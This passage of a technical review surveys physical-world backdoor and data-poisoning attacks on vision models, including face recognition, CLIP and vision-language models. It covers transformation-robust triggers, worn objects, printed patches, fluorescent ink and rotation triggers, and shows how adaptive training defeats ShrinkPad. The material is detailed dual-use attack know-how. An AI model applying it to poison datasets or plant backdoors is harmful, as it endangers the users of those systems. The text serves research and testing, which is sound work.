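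When Pasquini and Böhme shifted the trigger, the backdoor's success declined unevenly, with peaks at multiples of eight pixels, perhaps because JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8. A tester who tries only one or two shifts could happen to choose one of these multiples and overestimate the backdoor's robustness. Tests with physical triggers in front of a camera agreed with the digital results.

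The yellow note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign still triggered the backdoor outdoors. The signs in their training pictures varied in position and size, and the trigger moved and scaled with them, so the network had probably already learned some tolerance to these changes. The CIFAR-10 images that Li and colleagues used did not vary in this way.

Their procedure may also have made the backdoor more fragile than it would be in a real attack. The software cropped the clean images at random, a common form of data augmentation (random changes to training images that help a network generalise), and added the trigger only afterwards. A victim who trains on scraped files would crop them with the trigger already in place. That would shift the trigger by up to four pixels and give the backdoor some robustness without extra work by the attacker.

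### A cheap defence, and how training defeats it

A defender can exploit this fragility without knowing what the trigger looks like. Li and colleagues tested two changes to incoming images. Flip mirrors the image from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels, places it at random within the original frame, and fills the remaining space with black. Both take almost no time and need neither clean data nor access to the model's weights.

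On VGG-19, one of the two networks tested, shrinking images by four pixels reduced the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 1.6% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%. Flipping them reduced the success rate to 1.1% and kept clean accuracy higher, at 91.0%, but it had no effect on a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger.

Much of ShrinkPad's effect probably comes from moving the trigger out of its original corner. An image shrunk by two pixels fits back into its frame in 3 × 3 = 9 positions, one of which leaves the trigger in that corner. If all positions are equally likely, the trigger stays there in 11% of images. Shrinking by four pixels gives 25 positions and lowers the share to 4%. BadNets succeeded 22.7% of the time with two-pixel shrinking and 1.6% with four-pixel shrinking.

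Image changes that left the trigger in place were poor defences. Li and colleagues added enough noise to reduce ResNet-34's clean accuracy to 36.4%, and the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. Random changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also gave little protection.

An attacker who expects ShrinkPad can train for it. Li and colleagues gave each poisoned image a random flip and then shrank and padded it by up to four pixels. They drew only one random combination for each image. These are the attack success rates on VGG-19, in per cent:

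| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 | Shrink by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | static | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| BadNets | transformed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended (faint trigger) | static | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Blended (faint trigger) | transformed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | static | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
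| Label-consistent (clean-label) | transformed | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

Against BadNets, the defence stopped working completely. The attacker only had to know the range of possible sizes and positions of the shrunken image. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the same work, points out that an adaptive attack is easy once the attacker knows which transformations the defender uses. An attacker who doesn't know can guess common ones.

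The label-consistent attack also became more robust, but its success on ordinary images fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to its smaller number of poisons. The attack poisoned 25% of the target class, which is 2.5% of the dataset because CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, whereas BadNets poisoned 25% of the whole dataset. Most attackers could not add nearly that many poisons to someone else's data unnoticed, so the 100% figures don't show how well a small number of transformed poisons would work.

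When Li and colleagues tested the attack against the defences, they applied the same random transformations to the clean training images as to the poisoned ones, and any test of this kind should do the same. If only the poisoned images had black borders, the network could learn the border as a second trigger, and ShrinkPad would then activate the backdoor without the original trigger. *Backdoor Attack with Transformation-based Triggers*, or *BATT* (2022), exploits this effect by using a particular spatial transformation, such as a rotation, as the trigger.

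The physical evidence is much more limited. Li and colleagues printed some CIFAR-10 test images that already contained the trigger and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed a few pictures unlike anything in the dataset. The model trained on transformed poisons labelled every picture they show as "deer", the target class, while the static backdoor had no effect. The test used only a handful of photographs, and they report no success rate over a larger set. Because the trigger was part of each printed picture, the test also provides little evidence about a trigger that is a separate object with its own lighting and angle.

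### PTB and real objects

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, applied the idea to face recognition and used a wider set of transformations. They call the method physical transformations for backdoors (PTB). The attacker photographs several people wearing the trigger, labels the photographs as the target person and adds them to the training data. During training, the software changes these photographs in five ways:

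- It rescales them by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, to imitate changes in distance.
- It turns them horizontally and vertically by up to 90 degrees, to imitate different camera angles.
- It rotates them within the plane of the image, as when a person tilts their head.
- It changes their brightness.
- It adds random noise.

Each poisoned photograph has a 50% chance of staying unaltered in each round, so that the trigger also works under normal conditions. The expected loss for one poisoned photograph is

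$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(F_\theta(x'_j), y_t) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(F_\theta(t(x'_j)), y_t)\big]$$

which is EOT with half the probability on the original image. The label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 shows why this might help. It did better on shrunken test images than on ordinary ones, perhaps because training had rarely shown the network an unshrunken trigger.

The journal version, Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *PTB*, reports tests with three physical triggers on two face datasets. The poison rate was 0.5%. Under varied physical conditions, the attack success rates were:

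| Trigger | YouTube faces, without PTB | YouTube faces, with PTB | VGG faces, without PTB | VGG faces, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 5% | 78% | 21% | 78% |
| Triangle | 11% | 82% | 20% | 86% |
| Glasses | 9% | 79% | 13% | 85% |

The gain is large and appears with every trigger on both datasets, so this is much better evidence than the printed CIFAR-10 pictures. PTB did not reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, and the attack's success rate with it reached 100% under simple conditions.

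The preprint's YouTube experiment used 100 training images for each of 100 people. If the 0.5% poison rate refers to that whole training set, about 50 photographs were poisoned, or about a third of all the images labelled as the target person. Someone who looked through that person's folder would have a good chance of noticing them.

PTB also needs more control over training than its description as data poisoning suggests. The attacker changes the poisoned images in every round, which only someone who runs the training can do. An attacker who can only contribute files would have to transform them beforehand, with one fixed version of each, or contribute more files. Over the preprint's 30 rounds, 50 photographs would give 1,500 training views, about half of them transformed, while 50 fixed files would give only 50 different images. The results in the table therefore probably overstate what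 an attacker who only contributes files could achieve.

The simulated angles are also crude. Rotating a photograph as a flat sheet makes the face narrower, whereas a real head that turns shows its other side and may hide the trigger. At 90 degrees, the sheet has no visible width. PTB doesn't simulate blur either, although a distant face will be blurred when the system crops and enlarges it. The success rates suggest that the simulation was good enough for the test conditions, but they don't show which of the five transformations mattered.

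Because PTB transforms the poisoned photographs, the network might also learn to weakly associate dark, noisy or tilted faces with the target person. Accuracy on ordinary test images would not reveal this. A tester could check by photographing people without the trigger under the same conditions and counting how often the model misidentifies them as the target.

### A small subnetwork trained for the camera

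A backdoor attacker can also skip the training data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who can overwrite part of a finished model's weights and knows its architecture but not the values of its weights. The attacker trains a very narrow subnetwork separately, swaps it in for an equally narrow part of the model, and connects its output to the score of the target class. The subnetwork $G_w$ should give zero on clean images and a large value $a$ when the trigger is present:

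$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[G_w(x)^2 + \lambda\,\big(G_w(T_{\text{phys}}(x)) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

The function $T_{\text{phys}}$ adds a randomly transformed trigger to the image. Qi and colleagues rotated the trigger around each of three axes by −60, −30, 0, 30 or 60 degrees, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions. For each training image, they picked one version, scaled it to between 32 and 96 pixels, changed its brightness and placed it somewhere on the image. This uses the expectation in the same way as PTB, except that the attacker transforms only the trigger, not the scene around it.

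On a VGG-16 model for ImageNet, the backdoor succeeded on 85.8% of images with simulated triggers and on 21 of 28 real photographs (75%) from seven scenes. The model labelled all nine clean photographs correctly. These results show that the backdoor works through a camera, but with only 28 photographs, the true success rate could be well above or below 75%.

Making the trigger work physically required a larger subnetwork and reduced clean accuracy more. For an ordinary digital patch, a subnetwork one channel wide was enough, and clean accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.6%. The physical trigger needed two channels, and clean accuracy fell to 67.2%. An owner who rechecks accuracy after installing the model would be much more likely to notice the physical version. Comparing the weights with the originals would expose both.

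### Noise that makes photographs useless for training

The most direct transfer of EOT to data poisoning is protective. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed that people add faint noise to their photographs before posting them, so that models trained on scraped copies would learn little from them. This is a form of clean-label, indiscriminate poisoning.

Evasion noise raises a model's loss. This noise lowers it:

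$$\min_\phi \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell(F_\phi(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

The inner step finds noise that makes image $x_i$ as easy as possible for a surrogate model to classify correctly, and the outer step trains the surrogate on the result. When someone else later trains on these images, the noise predicts the labels so well that the loss soon nears zero, and further training teaches the network little about what the pictures show. With noise on every CIFAR-10 training image, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.8% to 19.9%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

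The effect on the whole model nearly disappears when some of the data is clean. A model trained with noise on 80% of the images reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for a model trained only on the clean 20%. The noisy images added little, so the method can keep someone's own pictures from being useful for training, but it cannot ruin a large dataset that also contains clean images.

Adversarial training breaks this protection. In this kind of training, the software alters each image to raise the loss as much as possible within a small limit, and the network learns from the altered image. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found that with changes of up to 4 out of 255 per pixel, a model trained on the images with the original noise reached 88.6%, almost the same as the 89.5% on clean data. They tried to design noise that would hold up, but it failed when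 the victim also used ordinary crops and flips. So they added EOT:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho_u} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\max_{\|a_i\| \le \rho_a} \ell\big(F_\phi(t(x_i + \delta_i) + a_i), y_i\big)\Big]$$

The software takes an image with protective noise $\delta_i$, crops or flips it at random, and searches for the small change $a_i$ that raises the loss most. It does this for five random transformations (four on ImageNet images), averages the gradients and adjusts $\delta_i$ to lower the loss. After several adjustments, it updates the surrogate and starts again with new images. The limit $\rho_u$ keeps the protective noise faint, and $\rho_a$ sets the strength of adversarial training that the noise should withstand. The distribution $T$ is the data augmentation that the victim is likely to use.

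EOT made the protective noise survive adversarial training. With noise of up to 8/255 and adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.2% when the noise was made with EOT and 89.4% when it was made without it. Fu and colleagues conclude that noise made without EOT gives no protection, but their results support this only for adversarial training. In ordinary training with the same crops and flips, noise made without EOT protected better, lowering accuracy to 18.6%, compared with 27.1% with EOT.

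The stronger noise had clear limits:

- Generating it for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for the original noise.
- It hardly affected DenseNet-121, a different kind of network from the surrogate. The model reached 81.5%, against 83.3% on clean data.
- With noise on 80% of the images and adversarial training of up to 4, accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 79.4% for a model that trained only on the clean fifth. The victim had learned a good deal from the supposedly protected images.

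In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested which part of this process protects the data. When they used adversarial changes in training the surrogate but not in crafting the noise, accuracy on the protected data fell from 46.7% to 37.9%, which means better protection. When they used them only in crafting the noise, accuracy rose to 88.3%. They suspect that the adversarial changes are too similar to one another, so the noise overfits to them. Replacing them with random changes lowered accuracy to 30.3% and cut the time from 22 hours to 6. The resulting noise also protected the data better when the victim blurred the images with simple filters before training.

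How well the improved version worked still depended on the victim's network. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, a VGG-16 model reached 57.11% accuracy with protected data and 57.14% with clean data, so the noise gave essentially no protection. DenseNet-121 did slightly better with the protected data. People who post photographs cannot know which network a scraper will use, and they cannot update the noise after posting, so averaging over image transformations addresses only part of their uncertainty.

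This noise is designed using EOT, but only over crops and flips of an image file, so EOT does not make it physically robust. A scraper copies the file directly, so the noise did not have to survive being photographed. In the main tests, it changes each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, well below the average error that Sharif and colleagues measured from printing and scanning.

### Choosing the transformations

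A badly built attack makes a defence look better than it is, so anyone who tests a defence against transformed triggers also has to choose carefully which transformations to include, how wide to make their ranges, and how many samples to draw.

The range of transformations used in training should match what will happen to the trigger, and too narrow a range can severely weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues trained their backdoor for shrinking by up to four pixels, its success rate stayed high up to that limit and dropped sharply beyond it. A defender could therefore shrink images further, but each extra pixel lowers clean accuracy, and the attacker can widen the training range too. Training with a wider range than the defence required left BadNets' success rate at about 100%, but the label-consistent attack, which used far fewer poisoned images, became weaker as the range grew.

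A poison's effect similarly depends on the strength of the perturbations used to craft it. In CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, a model adversarially trained at a strength of 4/255 reached only 31.9% accuracy when the noise was crafted with random changes of up to 4/255, but 67.5% when it was crafted with changes of up to 1/255. Liu and colleagues describe the loss from a mismatch as slight, but this gap is more than 35 percentage points. The results were also uneven, at 35.6% for changes of up to 2/255 and 62.1% for up to 3/255, so testers should repeat such runs before relying on them.

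The number of transformations to sample depends on what the attacker optimises. A backdoor with thousands of poisons can use one transformation per image, since the set as a whole covers the range. With a few dozen poisons, the attacker has to draw new transformations in each round or supply more images. In poison crafting, each image has its own noise, which has to work under many transformations, so averaging several draws at each step helps more. Liu and colleagues improved protection by nearly 8 percentage points by increasing the number of draws from one to six.

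A few measurements can show which choice went wrong:

- High success on simulated views but low success on photographs suggests that the simulation lacks something the camera does, such as blur.
- A sudden drop at a certain distance, angle or shift suggests that the training range ended there.
- Lower success on the unaltered trigger suggests too wide a range for the number of poisons, or too few unaltered examples in training.
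- Lower clean accuracy suggests that the backdoor is using capacity the model needs for its ordinary task.
- If transformed images without the trigger receive the target label, the network has learned the transformation as a trigger.

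## Objects, printed patterns, inks and materials as triggers

An attacker who can train a model to tolerate changes in angle and light can use many kinds of triggers. Researchers have tried sunglasses, stickers, computed patterns, ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and the angle at which a road sign hangs. For lidar, which maps a scene with laser pulses, an object's material can also matter. A trigger has to cover enough pixels after resizing, sit where the network is sensitive, and differ from what the camera usually records, and few triggers do all three well.

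### Seven things to wear on a face

Wenger and colleagues ran the most thorough test of everyday objects. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven triggers. The attacker could add mislabelled photographs to the training data but did not control the training. The researchers retrained the last two layers of three pre-trained face-recognition networks and repeated each attack with each of the ten people as the target.

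These are the attack success rates at a poison rate of 25% of the whole training set, in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 (98) | 98 (90) | 96 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 94 (99) |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (92) |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 99 (90) | 95 (93) |
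| White tape | 98 (98) | 95 (97) | 81 (94) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 99 (100) | 98 (94) |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 (92) | 58 (89) | 85 (63) |

Except for the earrings, and white tape on DenseNet, every trigger had an attack success rate above 90% on every network. Wenger and colleagues call the drop in clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for sunglasses. But models without a backdoor scored 99–100%, so the dots and tattoos lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by about nine points, and an owner who expected near-perfect accuracy would probably investigate.

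The poison rate is also very high. The clean training set held about 428 photographs, so a 25% rate adds roughly 143 poisoned ones, while the target person has only about 43 genuine photographs. Anyone who opened that person's folder would see about three photographs of other people for every genuine one.

In a more realistic test, Wenger and colleagues added their ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures and let the attacker supply photographs of the volunteers only. A quarter of those photographs were poisons, labelled as one of the public figures. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98%, the outline tattoo 97% and the dots 85%, while white tape fell to 68%. The *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”* report success rates over 95% for sunglasses and the bandana in models with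 up to 500 people.

They also blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise, without changing the training data. Sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, kept working as triggers even when the model had begun to misidentify clean faces. For some smaller triggers, the success rate fell at about the same rate as clean accuracy. Poor image quality therefore offers little protection, because it tends to reduce recognition accuracy at least as fast as it reduces the trigger's success rate.

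The test photographs came from the same collection as the poisons, which probably helped the attack. As a check, Wenger and colleagues filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and the model gave the target label to 95% of the faces taken from the video. But the volunteers were people from the training data, so this does not show whether the attack would work for a stranger wearing the bandana.

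A smaller test used a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger on nine kinds of object, such as mugs and laptops, and the success rate reached about 90% at poison rates of 5–10%. This result is harder to interpret because the clean photographs came from ImageNet, while the researchers took every photograph with a sticker in their own surroundings. The network could have learned to recognise their rooms or their camera instead of the sticker. Photographs of the same objects without stickers would have shown which it had learned.

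### What varied photographs can replace

Wenger and colleagues did not model printers, lenses or viewing angles because their photographs already contained those effects. The photographs served as real samples for expectation over transformation (EOT), and the range of conditions the photographer captured determined the transformation distribution. The victim's data augmentation widened that distribution with mirror images, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10% of the image's width or height.

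Real photographs also include effects that are hard to simulate, such as the different folds a bandana makes each time or the reflection of a window in sunglasses. An attacker who has such photographs only has to get them into the dataset, whereas PTB requires the attacker to run the training.

A trigger may fail in conditions the attacker did not photograph, such as from across a car park if every photo was taken at arm's length. This kind of augmentation does not add distance or darkness. It is also unclear how much of the success came from variety and how much from the poison rate, which was fifty times the rate used by Xue and colleagues, whose physical triggers mostly failed without PTB. An attacker with few poisoned images may still need to simulate some of the variation.

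### Why the earrings failed

Earrings remained a weak trigger even at higher poison rates. On VGG16 their success rate reached only 80% at a poison rate of 40%, and by then clean accuracy had dropped to 75%. The tattoos were about as small and worked well, so size does not explain the result. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings' position was the cause and tested this in three ways.

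The researchers first computed class activation maps, which show the image regions that contribute most to a label. On a model with the earring backdoor, the maps concentrated on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. The researchers then moved the earring around the image digitally and trained a new model for each position. The attack's success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. Finally, they swapped the triggers' positions. Earrings in the middle of the face succeeded 99% of the time on VGG16. The success rate for sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% when they were moved to the neck, and the rate for the bandana fell from 98% to 72%.

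In the DenseNet results in the supplementary materials, triggers placed off the face still succeeded 86–100% of the time, and sunglasses did slightly better on the neck than on the eyes. But clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 82%, and heat plots of the errors show that backdoored models tended to assign the target label to clean faces they misclassified. Wenger and colleagues think that when a network cannot make good use of the trigger, it links the target label to facial features in the poisoned photographs instead. If so, part of the 85% for earrings on DenseNet comes from the model assigning the target label too often, which the success rate alone cannot distinguish from a working backdoor.

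The finding probably depends on how the victim trains. Only the last two layers were retrained, so the networks kept features from earlier training on faces, and those features may respond weakly to anything near the edge of the picture. If the victim retrained the whole network, the model might learn earrings as a trigger just as well. A safer rule for testers is to place triggers where the particular model is sensitive, which a heat map can show in advance.

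### Setting off the backdoor by accident

To measure how often lookalike objects activate a backdoor, Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves and masks. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. An office that used this model to control entry would notice the false activations within a day or so.

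The sunglasses backdoor looked much more selective. The accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network had learned that eyewear alone does not identify the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

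Accidental activation therefore depends as much on what the clean data contains as on the object. Chen and colleagues found no false activations in their test, but this may not hold for a dataset in which nobody wears glasses. An attacker can also reduce false activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data. Wenger and colleagues did this with five other bandanas, which cut false activations considerably but did not eliminate them. This method makes the backdoor harder to discover, but the attacker has to take and insert more photographs.

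### Patterns computed to resemble the target class

Sunglasses used as a trigger have no connection to the target person until training creates one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, call such triggers neutral because they barely change a clean model's prediction. A positive trigger already pushes a clean model towards the target class, so training only has to strengthen that tendency and the attacker should need fewer poisoned examples.

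The usual way to find one is to borrow the evasion attacker's optimisation. With a surrogate model $F_\phi$ and a set of images $S$, the attacker solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{x \in S} \ell(F_\phi(x + \delta), y_t)$$

If $S$ contains images of every class, the result is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes any image towards the target. According to Huang, Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues used such patches in 2020 as triggers for a clean-label attack on video recognition. Huang, Li and colleagues compute a separate, nearly invisible pattern for each image. This raises success on digital benchmarks but is useless on a real object, which needs a universal trigger because the attacker cannot know the photograph before the camera takes it.

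*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) restricts $S$ to the target class. The optimisation then searches for a pattern that makes the surrogate more confident that pictures of the target class belong to it. The surrogate already classifies most of these pictures correctly, but the resulting pattern concentrates the features that define the class. The attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes. Loosely related public images, such as other people's faces, are enough to build the surrogate.

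Narcissus needs far fewer poisoned images than an arbitrary trigger does. According to Zeng and colleagues, an arbitrary trigger added only to correctly labelled images had to be on about 70% of the target class in CIFAR-10 before it worked. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Narcissus succeeded on 85.81% of test images from any class when poisons made up 0.05% of the whole dataset. Earlier clean-label attacks succeeded on at most 1.72% at the same poisoning rate, even with knowledge of all the training data. Because the classes are of equal size, 0.05% of the dataset is 10% of the target class.

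Those figures are for digital triggers. Zeng and colleagues also adapted the pattern to real-world variation, applied it directly to objects and filmed the result, which they describe as the first clean-label backdoor to work in the physical world. The film shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how often it would fail. The basic trigger contains a lot of fine detail, so they made a smoother version to evade a defence that detects such detail. The smoother version would probably work better in front of a camera too.

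Anyone who tests an optimised trigger should first try it on a model trained on clean data. If the pattern already fools that model half the time, half of the measured success is ordinary evasion, and cleaning the dataset will not remove it.

### A patch that does the work of a backdoor

In *PatchBackdoor* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023), the attacker sticks a printed patch on something that is always in the camera's view, such as a wall or the bonnet of a car, without changing the data or the model's weights. The model works normally until a chosen object appears beside the patch. This is technically a two-part evasion attack, but the model's owner would experience it as a backdoor.

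The patch $p$ takes the place that the weights have in the joint loss of an ordinary backdoor:

$$\min_p \; \sum_x \Big[\alpha\,\ell\big(F(x \oplus p),\, F(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(F(x \oplus p \oplus c),\, y_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $x \oplus p$ is an image with the patch in it and $c$ is the trigger object. The first term trains the patch to leave the model's predictions unchanged. Its labels are the model's own outputs, so the attacker needs only unlabelled pictures of the scene. The second term trains the patch to produce the target label when the object appears. A weight $\alpha$ of 0.5 usually balances the two.

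A patch of a few thousand pixels has much less room for a hidden rule than a model's millions of weights, so clean accuracy drops. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 93–96% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points, even with an L-shaped border patch that filled about 39% of the frame. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, the attack succeeded 97–99% of the time and clean accuracy fell by at most 7 points. Yuan, Kong and colleagues count any misclassification of an image with the trigger as a success, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of attacks that must produce a chosen label. Success fell as the trigger moved away from the patch.

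To make a digital patch work once printed, the attacker photographs a printed calibration board placed where the patch will go. Markers on the board show how the surface bends and tilts, and blocks of known colours show how printing, light and camera change each colour. The attacker's software fits differentiable shape and colour transformations to these photographs and optimises the patch through them. This covers far fewer conditions than EOT over a wide range of views, but it may be enough for a fixed camera.

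In the physical test, which used an A4 patch below traffic signs and a model car as the trigger, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy was 90.73%. The victim was a small classifier trained on the researchers' own photographs, and they do not report how many photographs they used for testing. The attacker also has to read the model's weights or copy its behaviour. With a surrogate trained on the victim's outputs, the digital attack still succeeded 98.32% of the time. This is probably the most relevant attack in the group for a company that guards its data and weights but leaves the camera's surroundings open to the public.

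### Printed stickers and image-text models

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned images. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the lists for matching pairs similar. To classify an image, the model compares the image's list with those of phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. An attacker poisons training pairs by adding a trigger to the image and the target word to the caption.

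*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a small QR-style pattern as the trigger, because people are used to seeing QR codes on packaging and posters. The pattern covers about 0.5% of the image, at a random position. The attackers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-text pairs (0.3%), with "banana" as the target. They also controlled the training and added loss terms to keep the backdoor stable.

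For the physical test, they printed the triggers of six attacks as stickers and put them on fruit, vegetables, household goods and food packages. They took the photographs with two phones and deliberately included rotation, bent stickers, different distances and light, and partly covered triggers. The printer added its own errors of colour and edge. The models had seen only digital triggers in training. The success rates were, in per cent:

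| Attack | Digital trigger | Printed sticker |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.00 | 17.86 |
| TrojVQA | 98.25 | 16.00 |
| BadEncoder | 88.97 | 0.00 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 0.00 |
| VLTrojan | 2.69 | 0.00 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 65.03 |

The score of BadCLIP, the predecessor of BadCLIP++, fell from nearly perfect digitally to zero in print, so a high digital score is almost no guide to how a printed trigger will perform. VLTrojan also scored zero in print, but it had barely worked digitally, so its result adds no information about printing. Liang and colleagues attribute BadCLIP++'s better result to its QR-style pattern and the way the attack directs the model's attention to it, but the attacks differ in pattern, placement and training at once, so the cause is less clear. They don't report how many photographs they used, and they describe BadCLIP as working from some viewpoints, although their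 table lists its score as zero.

Even the best result lost about a third of its success when the trigger was printed. The face triggers of Wenger and colleagues did better with photographed poisons, though at a poison rate more than 80 times as high. An attacker might well close some of the gap by printing the QR-style stickers and photographing them for the training set. Real QR codes are an obvious source of accidental activation, so tests of this kind of trigger should include a few dozen of them.

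### Ink that appears under a lamp

A sticker on a road sign is always visible and affects every car that passes. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fluorescent ink, which is transparent in normal light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker paints the sign in advance and turns on the lamp when the target car arrives. The paper assumes that the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download.

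The trigger is a red heart in the upper half of the sign, chosen because it is simple, is common as graffiti and leaves the sign readable. The heart has to fit inside a triangular sign of height $h$ and width $w$, which limits its side to $s = hw/(4h + 2w)$. For a sign 60 cm high and wide, that is 10 cm, or just under 3% of the area of the surrounding box. Yuan, Xu and colleagues photographed the glowing heart at several distances, lamp strengths and levels of daylight, and used video interpolation to generate the steps in between. They then pasted the results onto signs in existing datasets, a low-effort way to combine real and simulated views.

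They tested two object detectors and two vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about a picture. With the camera and a 120-watt lamp 5 metres from the sign and ambient light of 1,000 lux, at least 94% of 104 photographs produced the intended error. With a 40-watt lamp, 84–89% did. The intended errors included missing a sign, reading a blank sign as a stop sign and mistaking another sign for a stop sign. Success dropped sharply once the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, and the attack could fail when the lamp was more than 20 metres away.

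Brighter surroundings weaken the glow. At 3,000 lux, the attack's success rate fell to 88% for the detector Faster R-CNN and 84% for the vision-language model MiniGPT-4. That was the brightest level in the light test, but it is typical of a gloomy day, and ordinary daylight is often well above 10,000 lux. A separate weather test reports success rates of 91–96% in sunny conditions. For the models included in both tests, these rates are higher than those at 3,000 lux, which is hard to explain unless the sign stood in shade.

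Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *FRBAT* (2026), report a much shorter range with a lamp of the same power. Their attacker only poisons the data, marking 5% of the whole dataset with faint green four-sided shapes that vary in form and position. By day, the glow was no longer clearly visible at 3 metres. At night, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time at 3 metres and between 50% and 100% of the time at 4 metres, depending on the angle. The rates move in steps of ten points, so each was probably measured on only about ten photographs.

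Differences in ink, lamp beam or daylight could explain the gap between the two studies. Wu and colleagues do not give a light-meter reading at the sign for their daytime test, so "daytime" could cover a wide range of brightness. The evidence so far supports fluorescent triggers at dusk, at night or in deep shade, with the lamp within a few metres, but not in full sun.

Digital tests by Wu and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on the trigger's size and the dataset. Shrinking the shape from 5% of the image to 1% cut success from 95% to 53% on German signs and from 95% to 6% on the smaller Belgian set. Poisoning 1% of the dataset gave 91% success on the German set but only 9% on the Belgian one, perhaps because 1% of a small dataset is very few pictures.

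Accidental activation is still possible with the lamp off. Yuan, Xu and colleagues designed their red heart to resemble real graffiti, so a heart painted by someone else might activate the backdoor in daylight. Their published tests do not cover this case.

### The angle of the sign itself

A trigger can be a rotation instead of an object. In *BATT*, the attacker rotates 5% of the training images by 16 degrees anticlockwise and gives them the target label. The attacker also rotates the rest by random amounts of up to 10 degrees but keeps their correct labels, so the network learns to associate only the 16-degree rotation with the target label. On German traffic signs, the backdoor succeeded 99.97% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 97.32%.

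In a small physical test, the researchers photographed real signs at different angles with a phone. The model labelled every sign at the chosen angle "speed limit 30" and classified the others correctly. The researchers do not report how many photographs they took, but the result is plausible because a rotation survives printing, blur, poor light and resizing better than almost any pattern.

Angles close to 16 degrees also activated the backdoor fairly often, so a sign that a lorry has knocked askew or a phone held at a slant could trigger it by accident. The attacker also has to alter the whole training set, because many other angles might activate the backdoor if the clean images weren't randomly rotated. Someone who supplies a finished dataset can do this, but someone who contributes a few hundred pictures can't.

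### Choosing what to test

| Trigger | Physical evidence | Visibility | Accidental activation | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn object | Over 90% for most objects on the face | Visible but ordinary | High unless clean data contains similar objects | Many photographs and wrong labels |
| Optimised pattern | Filmed demonstration | Odd texture if strong enough to print | Probably low | Surrogate model, few poisons |
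| Fixed patch and object | 100% in one small test | Patch always in view | Similar objects are a risk | Weights or a copy of the model, and access to the scene |
| QR-style sticker | 65% | Visible but ordinary | Untested; real QR codes are a risk | Poisoned pairs and control of training |
| Fluorescent ink | 84–100% at 5 metres in dim light; much less in one other study | Hidden until lit | Similar graffiti is a risk | Painted sign, a lamp nearby, and poisons or control of training |
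| Rotation | Every photograph in one small test | Looks like a crooked sign | High near the chosen angle | Control of the whole dataset |

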